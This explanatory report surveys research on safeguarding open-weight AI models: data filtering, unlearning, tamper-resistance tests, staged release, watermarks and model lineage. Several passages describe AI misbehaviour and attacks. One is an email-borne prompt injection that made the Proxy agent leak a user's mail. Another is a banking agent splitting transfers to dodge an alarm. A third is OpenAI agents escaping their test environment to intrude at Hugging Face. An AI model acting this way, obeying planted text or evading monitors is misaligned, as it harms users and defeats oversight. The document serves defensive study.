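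For shared safety infrastructure, the convening's participants mapped tools for five kinds of harm across five stages of work: collecting data, adjusting the model, filtering, testing and monitoring. Many of the tools duplicated one another or did not work together. Child safety had some of the clearest gaps, with no open benchmark, few tools for adjusting or monitoring models, and only English datasets listed. Because possessing abuse material is a crime, researchers also hesitate to share data without a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for those who meet stated conditions. More tools will not automatically help, because research cited by François and colleagues found faulty or discredited methods in many of the tools in an OECD catalogue of trustworthy AI.

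AI agents, which take actions such as booking travel or changing code, can cause harm through a series of steps that are each harmless alone. Ordinary filters miss this because they check one message at a time. François and colleagues imagine a bank's agent that can check balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. A $30,000 transfer would set off an alarm, but the agent could avoid it by scheduling three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning. They propose a catalogue of agent actions and their risks, monitors that check whole sequences of actions, research on how agents misread requests, and clearer rules on liability.

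Such protections make agents less independent. Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's co-authors, found in March 2025 that a single email could take over Convergence's web agent, Proxy, and make it send summaries of the user's mail to an attacker. OpenAI's Operator was better protected, partly because users had to watch while it worked on sensitive websites. The Institute of Global Politics has since pointed to a more serious case, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had left their testing environment. The intrusion made agent safety more urgent, but OpenAI was still testing those agents, and the convening's tools are for people who deploy finished models.

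The last direction concerns harms that most lists of AI harms leave out. These lists deal with users and offensive content, and neglect people affected by systems they never use, such as benefit claimants, suspects and civilians in war. François and colleagues compare AI with cars, which can protect their drivers well and still endanger pedestrians because of their size. A milder example is medical transcription software that put imaginary treatments into patients' records, an error that a filter for hateful or violent language would not detect. The participants recommended hazard lists for particular uses, stricter accountability, ways for injured people to seek redress, and records of where a system's data and labour came from. This is the least developed part of the agenda, and the paper's own map of tools leaves out most of these wider harms.

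### Whom the filters protect

The Columbia Convening gave content filters more attention than any other tool. But Casper and colleagues leave filters off their list of 16 open problems because anyone who holds the weights can easily disable them.

The two groups have different people in mind, but they agree on the facts. Casper and colleagues say that filters can be "very valuable to release" with open weights, and François and colleagues never suggest that a filter would stop a skilled attacker with a private copy. Kevin Klyman of Stanford signed both papers.

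| Situation | Who controls the filter | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager mentions self-harm to a companion app built on an open model | The app's developer, who wants it on | Yes, if it recognises the signs |
| A customer tries a well-known jailbreak on a shop's chatbot | The shop | Often |
| A clinic uses a model that invents treatments | The clinic | Hardly, because the error looks like ordinary text |
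| A group runs its own copy to plan a biological attack | The group | No |

A filter protects people when whoever runs the system wants it to work. That covers many people, because most users reach an open-weight model through someone else's app or server, but it does not cover the group in the last row of the table. There, the original developer can influence only the model, so the convening's premise that safety lies mainly in the system offers little help. The developer can still make the group's work harder by filtering the training data and making the model resistant to tampering.

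A company deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that determined attackers will run the model without its filter, however good the filter is. The filter's quality should still matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to deploy the same model.

The conflict is over priorities, since the harms need different safeguards. Money spent on a better Farsi filter may protect refugees from dangerous advice, but it won't reduce the risk from pathogens, which tamper-resistant training is meant to address. The convening gave more weight to harms that are common now, while Casper and colleagues gave more to deliberate modification of models, which may be rarer but could do far more damage. Neither paper has the data to compare the two, so for now the choice depends largely on how much weight one gives to the worst case.

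Both concerns apply to child abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic ones. No filter supplied with such a model will stop an offender who runs it at home, but a platform can still catch the images when someone uploads them. The usual method compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known images, and François and colleagues point out that it misses new ones. Better detection on platforms would therefore limit the spread of images that a model's own filter cannot prevent.

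### ROOST and the tools released since 2025

The main result of this work was ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that develops and gives away safety software. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) announced it at the Paris summit on February 10, 2025. François and colleagues credit Columbia and Mozilla with launching it, while Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* credits the four companies in its title. ROOST says it started with $28 million. Juliet Shen, who co-wrote the proceedings, became its head of product.

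The audience widened from developers who use open models to any online platform that has to deal with abuse. ROOST's two main tools reflect this. Osprey, which Discord donated, helps staff detect and investigate suspicious behaviour, and by 2026 it was processing more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations. Coop sends flagged content to human reviewers and files reports with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, from June 2026, reports that one unnamed adopter estimates it has cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The two tools do not yet exchange information, though ROOST is working on it.

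In October 2025, developers of AI applications got a tool closer to what the convening had requested. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight filter, tested with ROOST, that classifies content using a policy the developer supplies when running it. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussions of cheating, apply it at once and revise it the next day without retraining the filter. Developers can also read the filter's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that filters trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that this one is slow and takes a lot of compute to run on everything. In its own products, the company often uses a small, fast filter to select the content that needs a closer look.

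More filters followed in 2026 through the ROOST Model Community, a shared collection of open safety models. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak presents one that handles both images and text. In June, Mila (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced a partnership with ROOST because developers had few open tools to address chatbot-specific harms to young people. Mila's filter for detecting suicide risk has since joined the collection. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes software from Mozilla.ai, a Mozilla company, that addresses incompatibility between tools by letting developers try different filters through one interface. Pakzad and Nissani used the software for their test.

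The organisers returned to definitions in a paper that grew out of the first convening, co-written by Camille François of Columbia and published in *Communications of the ACM* in the summer of 2026. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), the paper describes how open each part of a system is and deliberately does not prescribe a correct level of openness. It therefore does not settle whether a developer should publish the weights of a particular dangerous model.

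Of the five directions, filters and shared infrastructure have received most of the visible work. Osprey and Coop deal with content and user accounts. They don't assess whether an agent's steps add up to something harmful, and neither is meant for harms from policing or war. François (2025) wrote in *ROOST in Review* that even in child safety, ROOST's first priority, some of the most urgently needed open tools were still unavailable. On November 10, 2026, two years after the convening asked for standard comparisons of filters, ROOST announced a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material.

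## Sixteen technical problems, part one: models that stay safe after modification

When people run a model without its content filter, the developer can protect against misuse only through the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concentrates on such protections. Casper and colleagues posted it in October 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in March 2026. Ten of its sixteen problems are about making a model that stays safe after strangers have modified it, or finding out whether it does.

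### The authors and their rule for inclusion

Four authors work at AISI, four at MIT, and two each at Stanford, Mila and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. One works at Hugging Face. Nobody listed an affiliation with a company that trains leading models, so the developers who would have to adopt these safeguards had no formal part in choosing them.

Casper and colleagues include only machine learning safeguards that are especially important for open-weight models and can't be trivially disabled. This excludes content filters, ordinary refusal training, and tests that only send prompts to a model. They don't claim that the remaining problems are the most useful to work on, but some were certainly neglected. They sort the problems into five categories: data filtering, tamper-resistant training and unlearning, tests of tampered models, staged release, and provenance. By their comparison,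 the Columbia Convening's proceedings covered only the first two.

Their standard for success is modest because, they write, "safeguards for any model can be undone" with enough retraining on enough data. A developer can only hope to make this so expensive or difficult that most people who would misuse the model give up. Experiments therefore measure tamper resistance by the amount of retraining a safeguard withstands, usually in training steps or tokens. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model splits text into.

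### *Deep Ignorance*

Data filtering has the best record of the safeguards on the list, largely because of one experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without certain biology texts and then tried to teach them the missing material. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI. Five of its ten members also signed the agenda, so the agenda's favourable view of filtering rests partly on its authors' own work.

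The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on different versions of the same text. Each model processed 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mix with more instructional and specialist material.

In the filter's first stage, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small AI classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could review the rest and keep the harmless ones in the training data. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

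For the main body of text, the team preferred removing too much to missing something, so they skipped the rescue stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the total. Their two filtered versions differed only in the final 50 billion tokens, where the strict one lost 9% of its documents and the milder one, which used the classifier, lost 5%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. A model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that second version,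 and did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The team then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences that developers add after training. One of these defences is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal signals. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. But it soon failed under retraining, even on harmless encyclopedia articles, which did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

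This is not much protection in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They suspect that good training data will be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That may be true of practical know-how that few people have written down, but it is less reassuring for knowledge in published papers. The team also says nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to the damage it can do.

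The models were also weak by commercial standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as these models.

### Which harms filtering prevents

Casper and colleagues' first open problem is how far the success of filtering biology from training data carries over to other harms. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked poorly for toxic language, willingness to go along with harmful requests, and narrower scientific topics. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss also had little effect, which suggests that the details of the method matter, but developers seldom publish enough details to compare methods.

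O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering failed with toxicity because rudeness needs no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Facts about a virus, by contrast, are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that misses those documents can't reconstruct the facts. Other researchers had found that models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to trick, apparently because they had seen too little bad behaviour to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to habits but not to technical knowledge. Their hypothesis fits the existing results, but they did not test it directly.

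A developer who filters a subject out of a model's training data could worry that the model won't know when to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this depends on how the data is filtered. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. When the filtering had removed individual medical words and phrases, the models learned the distinction and refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did. When it had removed whole documents, the models learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

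Hacking is a harder case because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend computer systems. Removing one use may therefore remove the other. Moonshot's filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent attempt.

### Filtering at full scale

The agenda's next problem is filtering in other languages, in images and video, and for much larger models. A blocklist of English terms would miss the same facts in Russian. A developer may also discover only after training that the filter let too much through, and then have to start again. When Casper and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether larger models would need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example that slips past.

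Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering medical text out of training data and found, encouragingly, that both had a larger effect as models grew. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering discards a whole article if it contains enough medicine. Token filtering cuts only the medical passages, so it can remove more medicine without losing as much ordinary biology. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

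Rathi and Radford labelled every token in a huge collection of text using a classifier with only 224 million parameters, and found that small, specialised classifiers beat larger general ones. Poor labels made the filter worse. The researchers could compensate by setting it to remove more, but this also removed more harmless text and required more training. These experiments involved only text, so the question about images and video remains open.

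Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can learn things that no single document teaches. Casper and colleagues say the relationship between training data and abilities is generally unclear, and ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter rightly approves. Rathi and Radford point out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted a French sentence or two, and researchers could then get basic French out of it. In other experiments, models have gone further and combined scattered hints into a fact that none of the documents stated. The better models become at this kind of inference, the less a developer can conclude from having removed the obvious sources. No theory predicts when models will make such inferences, so Casper and colleagues want experiments on realistic training data that show how much data a model needs to make them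 and how that amount changes with model size.

### Unlearning, and who tests it

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer with a finished model would prefer to remove the dangerous knowledge from it, and researchers have tried many ways to do this, from deleting parts of the network to simulating the attack during training. The results have been poor. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the agenda, Casper (2025) said it was "hard to overstate" how limited the progress had been.

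Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the defences, the best last several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. Part of the difference is in the units, since 10,000 examples make only 625 steps at 16 examples per step, the batch size in *Deep Ignorance*. People who build a defence also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, and it can fail against others. The few defences that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

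The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning added a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little more training could remove. If that is generally true, better unlearning methods may never work as well as filtering. Casper and colleagues leave this question open.

The same caution about who does the testing applies to *Deep Ignorance*, which attacked its own models. Two later studies included document filtering as a comparison, and it performed much worse in both. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much retraining to undo filtering as to undo a standard unlearning method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) undid it in a model with about a billion parameters using 100,000 tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

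These figures measure different things. The later studies stopped when the filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which had little medical knowledge to begin with. A model can also get better at predicting such papers by picking up their style, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a larger model answered questions on a narrower subject. The results are compatible, but developers cannot treat 300 million tokens as a general property of filtered models and would have to measure resistance again for each model and subject.

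### Suppressing knowledge during training

Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers applied them during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns most of what it knows. Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, published a test of this idea in November 2026.

They also used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous field. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then retrained each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one, choosing the settings that got there fastest. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

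| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the medical knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with each increase in size. Suppression also removed some knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, though less than token filtering or unlearning did at that size, and it barely reduced the model's general ability.

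Still, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty books, and 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that suppression makes recovery harder. Nobody has shown whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger, or for dangerous subjects.

Their results also show that testing a model only before retraining can be misleading. The 521-million-parameter model that had gone through unlearning initially did worse on medical questions than the one trained with suppression, yet restoring its knowledge took a tenth as much retraining. Something similar happened when the researchers let the ordinary and the suppressing steps share the running statistics that guide each weight change. The model then seemed to know far less medicine, but an attack reversed nearly all of the additional drop within its first few steps.

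### Removable modules

A developer may not want to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, could put it to good use. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that confines such knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete. The company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

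GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology modules always learn from the text, while the general part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Ordinary text trains the general part, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology modules afterwards leaves a model that behaves much as if it had never been trained on the virology texts.

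The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues needed only one training run to assemble versions that matched five separately trained filtered models. An unlearning method tested for comparison lost most of its effect under retraining, whereas GRAM held up about as well as filtering.

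However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. A simpler method, which trains a filtered model and then teaches it each sensitive subject through a small add-on, did equally well in this test. GRAM's modules worked better than these add-ons when several were switched on together.

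GRAM's most interesting advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers hid the subject labels of half the training data. Filtering failed badly because the unlabelled virology stayed in the general text. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while GRAM did as well as one that had completed 60%. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb further text on its subject even without a label. Real labelling errors will be less random, because a classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly. Roland and colleagues list that as a question for later work.

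They tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between the full and reduced versions widened with size. But Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The danger of a release depends on what a model can do, so a widening gap doesn't guarantee that a very large model without its virology modules would be safe.

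For open-weight releases, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. A company that only wants to publish a safe model gains little from this, because it could train one model on filtered data instead. A company that also wants to sell the complete model to approved customers gains more, because it would otherwise have to train two models. That company would have to guard the withheld modules as closely as the weights of a closed model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will, although AE Studio quotes Amodei as listing it among the "promising methods" for safer open weights. Nobody has yet shown that the modules stay separate after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

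### False beliefs and open books

Some researchers have proposed teaching a model wrong answers instead of leaving gaps in its knowledge. For example, Casper and colleagues suggest that false information about how to obtain child sexual abuse material could back up a model's refusals. The false belief may not hold when a user rephrases the question, or it may distort what the model says about related, harmless subjects.

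O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on a large scale and it failed. They had a language model rewrite their biology documents in two ways, once with errors that only an expert would notice and once with the content changed almost beyond recognition, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This slowed the models' learning of the real material only slightly, if at all, and often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions. They also think that the documents, rewritten one at a time without a common story, may have been too inconsistent to create a belief. A more careful attempt could still succeed, and Casper and colleagues ask for tests of whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

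A model may not need to know something to help with it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so filtering gives little protection when a user or a search tool supplies the text. Adding circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how the model handles such material, whatever the source. But no combination of defences held when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

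How serious this is depends on what the text contains. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson holding the abstract, so the test shows that the models could read off an answer, not that they could plan a long project from a stack of papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps. Human experts are better than novices at searching for information in their field, and models that lack knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching for information in it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. The answer matters a great deal for filtering, because people increasingly use models as agents that search the web on their own.

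### Testing a model that others will change

A developer that tests only the model it is about to publish learns little about the modified versions that will circulate a month later. In his 2025 talk, Casper estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. Yet when Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported testing it under hostile retraining before release. Without common tests, they warn, companies can pass an evaluation with superficial safeguards.

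The four remaining problems concern how to do such tests well, and one of them is the lack of shared benchmarks. Researchers report tamper resistance in steps, examples, tokens or hours of computing, and small changes in an attack's settings can change the outcome, which is why the results for document filtering are so hard to compare. Casper and colleagues knew of two toolkits for testing tampered models and considered neither complete. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a framework for systematic stress tests, expanding an earlier tool called SafeTuneBed. Casper and another signatory of the agenda, Kellin Pelrine of the safety research group FAR.AI, worked on it. A common benchmark would make defences comparable, but it would also give developers a fixed target, and the history of unlearning suggests that many defences would pass it and then fail against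 other attacks.

That is partly why Casper and colleagues also ask which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. In most studies, researchers only retrain the model. People can also compress a model, merge it with another or interfere with its internal signals while it runs, and each of these can weaken safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Other changes add ability. A little extra training or more time to reason can raise a model's scores well above those its developer published, so an estimate based on the original model may be too low even if the model had no effective safeguards to remove. Testers can only establish a minimum for what a modified model can do, because a better attack might have recovered more.

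Casper and colleagues go further and doubt whether tamper resistance can yet stop anyone. Thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, whether a defence lasts 500 steps or 5,000 is scientifically interesting but matters little for a release decision, unless suitable training data are hard to get. Studies of how much time, money and expertise people need to assemble such data would therefore help a developer more than another tenfold increase in the number of steps a defence withstands. The only evidence on this so far is a single cost figure for a harmless substitute for such data.

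Since nobody can test every attack with every setting, the agenda also calls for research into which attacks are redundant. If three kinds of attack always succeed or fail together, testers could run only the cheapest and spend the rest of their budget elsewhere. Finding these redundancies requires large experiments that test many attacks against many defences. A small company releasing its first model is unlikely to pay for such experiments, although it would benefit from the results.

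The last evaluation problem is the number of models already in circulation. Platforms such as Hugging Face have trouble finding uploads that break their rules, and retraining each model to see what it could be modified to do would cost far too much. Cheap screening could identify suspicious models for closer testing. Knowing which models were derived from which would also help, because a weakness in one widely copied model may have passed to hundreds of others.

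## Sixteen technical problems, part two: staged release, tracing models and what developers report

The other six problems in Casper and colleagues' agenda concern how developers release a model in stages and how people trace it afterwards. Staged release lets a developer learn what people do with a model while there is still time to change plans, and tracing provides information about where copies have gone, but neither makes published weights harder to misuse.

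### Releasing part of a model

The simplest way to stage a release is to offer a test version or an API first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues leave these options out because they raise no technical problem specific to open weights. They think a fine-tuning API is easier to run during a staged release than at other times. A company normally wants to block harmful training data, so customers may disguise it. A company about to publish the weights would rather accept the data and see what people try to build, so customers have little reason to disguise it.

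The technical problems start when a developer releases only part of a model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer sends a list of numbers to the next. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on a server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a phone runs a small first segment and the server runs most of the model. A developer could instead release most layers for people to study and keep a few that it can switch off.

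Hiding layers works as a control only if users can't copy them. A user can send many inputs through the hidden part, record the outputs, and train a replacement to produce the same results. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Nobody understands well how the effort an attack takes changes with the size of the model, the share of it that stays hidden, or where the developer splits it. Developers therefore have no sound basis for deciding how many layers to hide.

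Most research on split models is about protecting the user's text from the server. For example, *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how much of the text someone could recover from the numbers sent to the server. Recovery fell to about 44% with four layers on the user's machine and about 35% with eight. These figures matter to a hospital that sends patient notes to a cloud service, but they don't measure how well the server's layers resist theft.

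Splitting a model also slows it down, because the model generates one token at a time and every token requires an exchange across the split. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Casper and colleagues want designs that send less data in fewer messages. Until such designs exist, a split version may also be a poor test of full release, since people are unlikely to use a slow model as they would a fast one.

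### Locked and encrypted models

A developer could instead publish the whole model in a form that runs only under certain conditions. One such method, hardware locking, ties the model to particular chips. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tried two ways of doing this. They made some models incompatible with quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, and tied others to traits of a chip, such as the number of clock cycles it needs for arithmetic. Both locks reduced performance only slightly and made the models much less usable on other hardware. But they only deter unauthorised use, and someone willing to rework the model could still get past them.

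Stronger protection for model weights needs secure hardware, which smaller developers and many users don't have. Many ordinary processors contain a protected area that could keep weights secret, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) notes that these areas lack the memory and speed to run a full language model.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt requests to it, so every request would still go through the developer's API. Casper and colleagues wrote that existing systems could handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, have since run a model with 8 billion parameters on one high-end Nvidia chip,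 taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token input. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, needed just under 100 seconds for each token the same model generated, so a 500-token answer would take nearly 14 hours.

A model encrypted for staged release would run even more slowly than these times suggest. Both teams aimed to protect the user's prompt, and Fan and colleagues left the model's weights unencrypted. With encrypted weights, the computer would have to multiply encrypted numbers together throughout the model, which takes longer. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encryption to help with safety only in niche applications, and the faster systems give little reason to disagree.

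### Watermarks that survive modification

A watermark is a hidden pattern, detectable by software, that can help people recognise a model or its writing once the weights are public. Developers of closed models usually add it as the model picks each word, but anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. The pattern then has to survive any changes users make to the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods of the time against quantization, pruning (setting some weights to zero), merging with another model, and fine-tuning. No method survived all of these changes, though most survived some.

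Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, have since done better by changing only the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Their change slightly raises the scores of tokens on one of many secret lists, chosen by the meaning of the preceding text. To check a passage, the developer compares how likely the watermarked and original models are to write it. On two models with about 7 billion parameters, this caught at least 99% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Quantization made almost no difference. After someone fine-tuned one of the models to follow instructions, the detector still caught all its news-style passages but only 70% of its answers to instructions, and chatbots mostly write such answers.

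OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights private. Otherwise anyone could subtract them from the watermarked weights and expose the watermark. OpenStamp is therefore no use for the many models whose original weights are already public.

Merging was the hardest change for earlier watermarks, and Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained their watermark to withstand merging. At every training step, they blended the model with its unmarked original, then adjusted the model so that the blend would still carry the watermark. This raised detection by 25 percentage points on average with one common merging method. But fine-tuning their main model, which had 8 billion parameters, still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject of the new training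 and 28–40% in other subjects.

One watermark's resistance to a change is also weak evidence that another watermark will resist it. Quantization, which OpenStamp withstood, reduced detection for *MarkTune* (2025) from 96% to 75%, and merging reduced it to 58%. Casper and colleagues point out that no standard benchmark covers realistic combinations of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. At the 1% false-alarm rate common in these tests, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

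### Inferring which model descends from which

Watermarks need the developer's cooperation in advance, but ancestry inference, which Casper and colleagues call heritage inference, works on models as they are, by looking for similarities that suggest they are related. Hugging Face lets people state which model they started from but doesn't require or check this, and over 60% of models there have no parent listed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the platform, used human annotators to look up each model's parent in its documentation.

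Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026) automates the comparison. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions, and compares this sample with those of 37 well-known base models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that a model still closely resembles its parent. In their test, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, as are others in this field. For example, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) used 27 pairs of unrelated models.

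Comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of models. The 55 models in Bin Adil and Aamir's public family tree form 1,485 pairs, which they cut to 475 by ruling out pairs with different numbers of layers. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, which gives about 4.2 trillion pairs. One computer would need 133 years to compare them all at a thousandth of a second each. If the same filter removed two thirds of the pairs, more than a trillion would remain. The platform also keeps growing, and a thousand new models in a day would add 2.9 billion comparisons.

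Comparing each model only with the 37 base models would take about 107 million comparisons, or 30 hours at the same speed. Reading the samples would take longer. At two minutes per model, one connection would need 11 years to read samples from 2.9 million models, though many machines could share the work. Comparing models only with base models can also show that a model descends from Llama, but not that it came through a particular fine-tuned version with its safeguards removed, which an investigator may need to know.

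Casper and colleagues also list kinds of descent that existing methods miss. One is merging, which gives a model several parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir have made progress on it. Merging is close to taking a weighted average, so the sample from a merged model is roughly the same average of its parents' samples, and their tool can solve for the proportions. For a model that its maker had mixed from three parents at 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. However, someone has to suggest the possible parents first.

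Distillation is harder to trace because the new model learns from the old one's outputs and inherits none of its weights, so comparing weights can't detect it. People can also rearrange a model's weights to hide its origin without changing what it does, which defeats most of the tool's measurements.

Other methods examine a model's behaviour. The tests in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) need only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts, and the benchmark covers 25 family trees. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that requires a record of the order in which a model saw its training data, which few developers publish. The test found a model on Hugging Face that matched the training order of a sister version, so the model is probably mislabelled.

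Mistakes in tracing models can damage reputations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a measure of the weights in a Huawei model correlated at 0.927 with the same measure in an Alibaba model, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the analysis later disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set their tool to give no verdict in doubtful cases, and it reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from another model.

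### Proving how a model was trained

When a developer says it filtered virology out of its training data, people have to take its word for it. Proof of training would let them check the claim cryptographically. The developer would publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. In principle, this could show that a model's training left out certain documents or included a particular safety procedure.

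Generating the proof takes prohibitively long because it has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take over 100 days, and language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer instead prove how well a specific set of weights performs on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts. By adding up timings for the parts of the calculation, they estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

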